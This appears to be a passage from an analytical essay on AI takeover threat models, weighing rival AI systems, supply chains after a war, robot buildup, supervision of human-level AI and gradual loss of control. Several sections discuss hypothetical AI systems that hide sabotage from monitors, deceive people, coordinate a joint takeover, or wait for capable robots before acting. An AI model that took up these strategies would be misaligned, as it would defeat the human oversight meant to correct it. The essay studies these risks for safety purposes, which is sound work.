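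Lee also argues that people could consult rival AI systems. He expects competing companies to match any leading system within months, so a rogue AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best one. Christiano doubts that this advice would be reliable when it mattered. While a takeover looks impossible, each system has a reason to behave, since other systems would help people stop it. If a war or another shock made success look likely, all of them might have a reason to join in. But a joint takeover assumes that different companies' systems have similar flaws and expect one another to act. A system that already had a lot of influence might prefer to protect it by exposing the others. Nobody knows whether rival systems would be more likely to join a takeover or expose it, so they offer some protection but not dependable protection.

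### Supply chains after a conflict

A war big enough to defeat humanity would probably also cut off the trade that AI systems need for electricity and spare parts. This is a serious problem for any account in which the war comes before robots can run the economy, because even if the AI systems won, their data centres would soon lose power.

Proponents can answer that a small number of AI systems could survive on solar panels and use a few remotely operated robots to collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings. A 400-watt panel produces perhaps a sixth of its rated power on average, so a one-kilowatt chip would need about fifteen panels, plus batteries. On Karnofsky's assumptions, that chip could run ten copies of a human-level AI. A thousand copies would need 100 chips and about 1,500 panels, and the panels would fit on a supermarket roof.

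So a remnant might survive, but to rebuild it would need robots that can repair one another without new parts, and today's robots break down too often for that. A system that understood the problem would avoid a fight until it had better robots, as the AI system in *AI 2027* does. Fragile supply chains therefore make an early attack unlikely to succeed, but they don't protect against a system that waits.

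### Building robots for profit

Waiting for more robots would give people time to notice. There are now about 5 million factory robots. If that number doubled every year, it would reach a billion in nearly eight years. At the latest pace, doubling every six years, it would take about 46 years. Even the faster pace would leave time for scandals, elections and new laws.

However, the early stages of a takeover would look to people like a booming industry. Companies already install hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and few people treat this as a loss of control. Forethought expects the incentives to build more robots to be huge, because cheap physical labour could reduce hunger and disease and also produce weapons. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build the best AI and still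 come to dominate industry. A government that feared this would be reluctant to slow its own robot makers. In *AI 2027*, the AI system's superhuman persuasion only makes the rollout go more smoothly, since the rollout is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

This reply is more convincing than Karnofsky's secret headquarters because it doesn't require any AI system to deceive anyone. But people who want robots for their own purposes also want to control them. A factory owner wants machines with a stop button, ideally one that works without software. If thousands of owners use different suppliers and keep such buttons working, millions of robots would not necessarily give any AI system much physical power. The buttons, and having people close enough to press them, matter far more if most of the robots take their instructions and updates from one or two AI systems.

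Governments can also act quickly on a danger they recognise. According to Binder, the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities. Restricting one company's model is easier than recalling robots from thousands of factories, but the example is still evidence against scenarios in which officials never react.

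People may notice the danger and still not decide to stop. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower tells the press that the system may be hostile, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The committee still votes 6–4 to continue, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and the scenario has an alternative ending in which the company slows down. The outcome in the scenario therefore depends on a few people's judgement, well before anyone has built the robots.

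### If AI stays near human level

If AI systems become about as capable as good professionals but not much better, and companies adopt them over decades, the scenario in *AI 2027* fails as written, because it relies on a system that goes through a century of its own progress in six months. *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if the system were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong, because the system also has to hide its sabotage from its monitors and design its successor without anyone understanding the work, which lobbyists can't do. The more modest idea that officials may come to depend on an adviser whose interests differ from theirs still holds.

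Karnofsky wrote his account for human-level systems, so it depends on their numbers and on their acting together, not on superior intelligence. If companies added copies gradually, they would have time to build ways of supervising them. With one supervisor for every thousand copies, 300 million copies would need 300,000 people, which is not an absurd number for a large economy. But a supervisor who checks one decision in a thousand can catch careless mistakes and might still miss a coordinated plan.

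Forethought's first stage would still happen in a weaker form, because bringing ordinary firms closer to the best ones requires only good managers. But robotics might keep progressing at about its present pace without superhuman engineers to speed it up, and people would then do the physical work for much longer.

The slow version of *What failure looks like* fits gradual growth best. Christiano notes there that the broad deployment he describes becomes less likely if AI improves very quickly. But one of his reasons for expecting people to fail, that human reasoning can no longer keep up, is weaker for near-human AI. People could usually follow its work given enough time, as one auditor can follow another's, and they could use AI systems to help check other systems. The remaining worry is that firms and ministries would have little reason to pay for this checking while the measured results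 looked good, and that the people who knew how to do it would retire.

### A loss of control with no decisive moment

In that slow version, people could lose control without robots being involved at any stage. Regulators might rely on figures that AI systems produce, firms might be unable to change suppliers without losing money, and politicians might lose elections if they proposed a costly change. People would still be physically able to cut the power, and would have lost control only in the sense that they were unlikely to make any decision that led to a shutdown.

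Such a loss of control can start without robots, but it is harder to be sure that it would last, because people could keep trying to regain control for as long as AI systems needed their labour. Suppose, as an illustration, that people have a 5% chance each year of regaining control until robots can replace them, and no chance afterwards. If the robots arrive after 15 years, there is a 46% chance that people never regain control. If the robots take 50 years, the chance is 8%. How quickly robots improve therefore matters even if they play no part in the original loss of control.

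The result depends heavily on the yearly chance that people regain control, which nobody knows. If people were comfortable, divided and used to the arrangement, that chance might be 0.5%. They would then have about a 61% chance of still being without control after a century, even if nobody built a capable robot in that time.
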